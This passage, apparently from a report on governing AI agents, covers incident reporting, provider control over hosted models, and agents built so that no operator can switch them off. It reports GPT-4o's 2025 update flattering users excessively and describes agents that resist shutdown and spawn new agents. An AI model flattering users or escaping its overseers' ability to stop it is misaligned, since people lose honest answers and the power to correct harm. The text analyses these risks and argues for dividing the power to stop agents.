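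Few companies share this information. According to Reid and colleagues, the main public databases of AI incidents record harms only once they become public, and companies keep quiet to protect their reputations. Nobody collects the less dramatic failures that companies find and fix internally, although these would probably be more useful to other deployers. For companies that run agents in a shared system, Reid and colleagues recommend making incident reports compulsory and agreeing beforehand how everyone will respond to a data leak.

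A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. Knight's staff received 97 messages about the fault that nearly ruined the company, but didn't act on them. A supplier's warning doesn't help the retailer if it sits unread in a shared mailbox over the weekend.

### Steering through a shared model

Many deployers run their agents on a model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider can change the behaviour of all these agents by updating the model. It can also halt an agent instantly by banning the account or withdrawing the service through which the agent uses the model (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025, *Trustless Autonomy*).

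Changing the underlying model may be the fastest way to correct agents that belong to hundreds of organisations, because the deployers do not have to do anything. It can also spread mistakes just as fast. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, although the tests before release had looked good. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, and the withdrawal corrected the problem for everyone who used that version. Those users were mainly people chatting with the model, but agents acting on a model's judgement could have done irreversible harm before the update was withdrawn.

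Providers often let deployers stay on a fixed version of a model so that deployers can test a new one before switching. If a retailer's agents work well, this protects them from a surprise change. But it also delays safety corrections until each deployer switches, unless the provider withdraws the old version. A provider could apply urgent fixes immediately and leave other changes to the deployers, but it would then decide what counts as urgent.

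A model provider that can end or alter any deployment at any time has a form of central control that may be stronger than an approval office's, even though it does not approve deployments in advance. It could use this power for commercial reasons as well as for safety. It knows little about what each deployer's agents are doing, so it is better placed to correct a fault in the model than a deployer's badly worded refund policy. A deployer can reduce its dependence by keeping a second provider's model ready, but it has to test its agents on both.

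The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download and run them. The developer can't recall those copies. It can publish a corrected version, but each deployer decides whether to install it, and the developer may not know who the deployers are. Hu and colleagues note that open-weight models can also cost less to run, keep data private and give users more control. A retailer that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that a provider will suddenly change or withdraw the model.

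Even if the developer can no longer control the agent, the retailer can still switch off its own computers. The danger comes mainly from deployers who don't hear about a fault or don't care about it.

### Agents that no operator can stop

Some developers build agents that even the deployer can't switch off. These agents control their own digital money and run on networks that no single company owns. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents whose infrastructure prevents any one party, including the deployer, from overriding them. On Spore.fun, one such platform, agents can also create new agents.

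Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed experts, founders and developers involved with such agents about why they want them. One reason is resistance to censorship, since a government or company can't simply order an operator to shut the agents down. Another is that their owners can't secretly manipulate them. Supporters also value community ownership and see the agents as a shared resource that no company controls.

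These are advantages in some cases. If an agent manages a fund for thousands of people, its founder should not be able to take the money or quietly rewrite the rules. Some of these systems also let outsiders verify which program is running, so users don't have to take the operator's word for it. At Barings, records that no insider could alter would have made it harder for Nick Leeson to hide his losses.

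But the same protection also keeps out an honest person who wants to fix a mistake. Language models make errors and can be tricked, and Hu and colleagues argue that sealing a model against interference may increase the harm if its decisions are wrong. In the earlier formula, the delay has no upper limit. An agent that loses £20 an hour through a faulty rule will lose £480 a day until its money runs out, and if it earns more than it loses, it may never stop.

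Hu and Rong's main objection is that accountability is spread across the agent's designers, the companies and volunteers that provide the computers, the people who govern the network and those who invest in it. Each can argue that someone else was responsible, and none may be able to stop the agent alone. If the agent cheats the retail group, the group can refuse to deal with it again but may have nobody to sue.

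Hu and Rong treat this independence as a matter of degree. The networks still depend on cables and data centres that companies own and governments regulate, so an agent may be very hard, but not impossible, to stop. The interviews show why people want such agents, but not how often the agents go wrong or how much harm they do.

The case for removing an operator's control is stronger for a short program with fixed rules, which people can check thoroughly before launch, than for a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. For an agent built on such a model, the best protection against a dishonest operator is probably to divide the power to stop the agent. Nine independent trustees could share that power, with any five able to use it. No single operator could then take over the agent, and people could still stop it when it went wrong. If each trustee has a 90 per cent chance of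 being reachable within an hour, independently of the others, there is about a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching at least five in that time.
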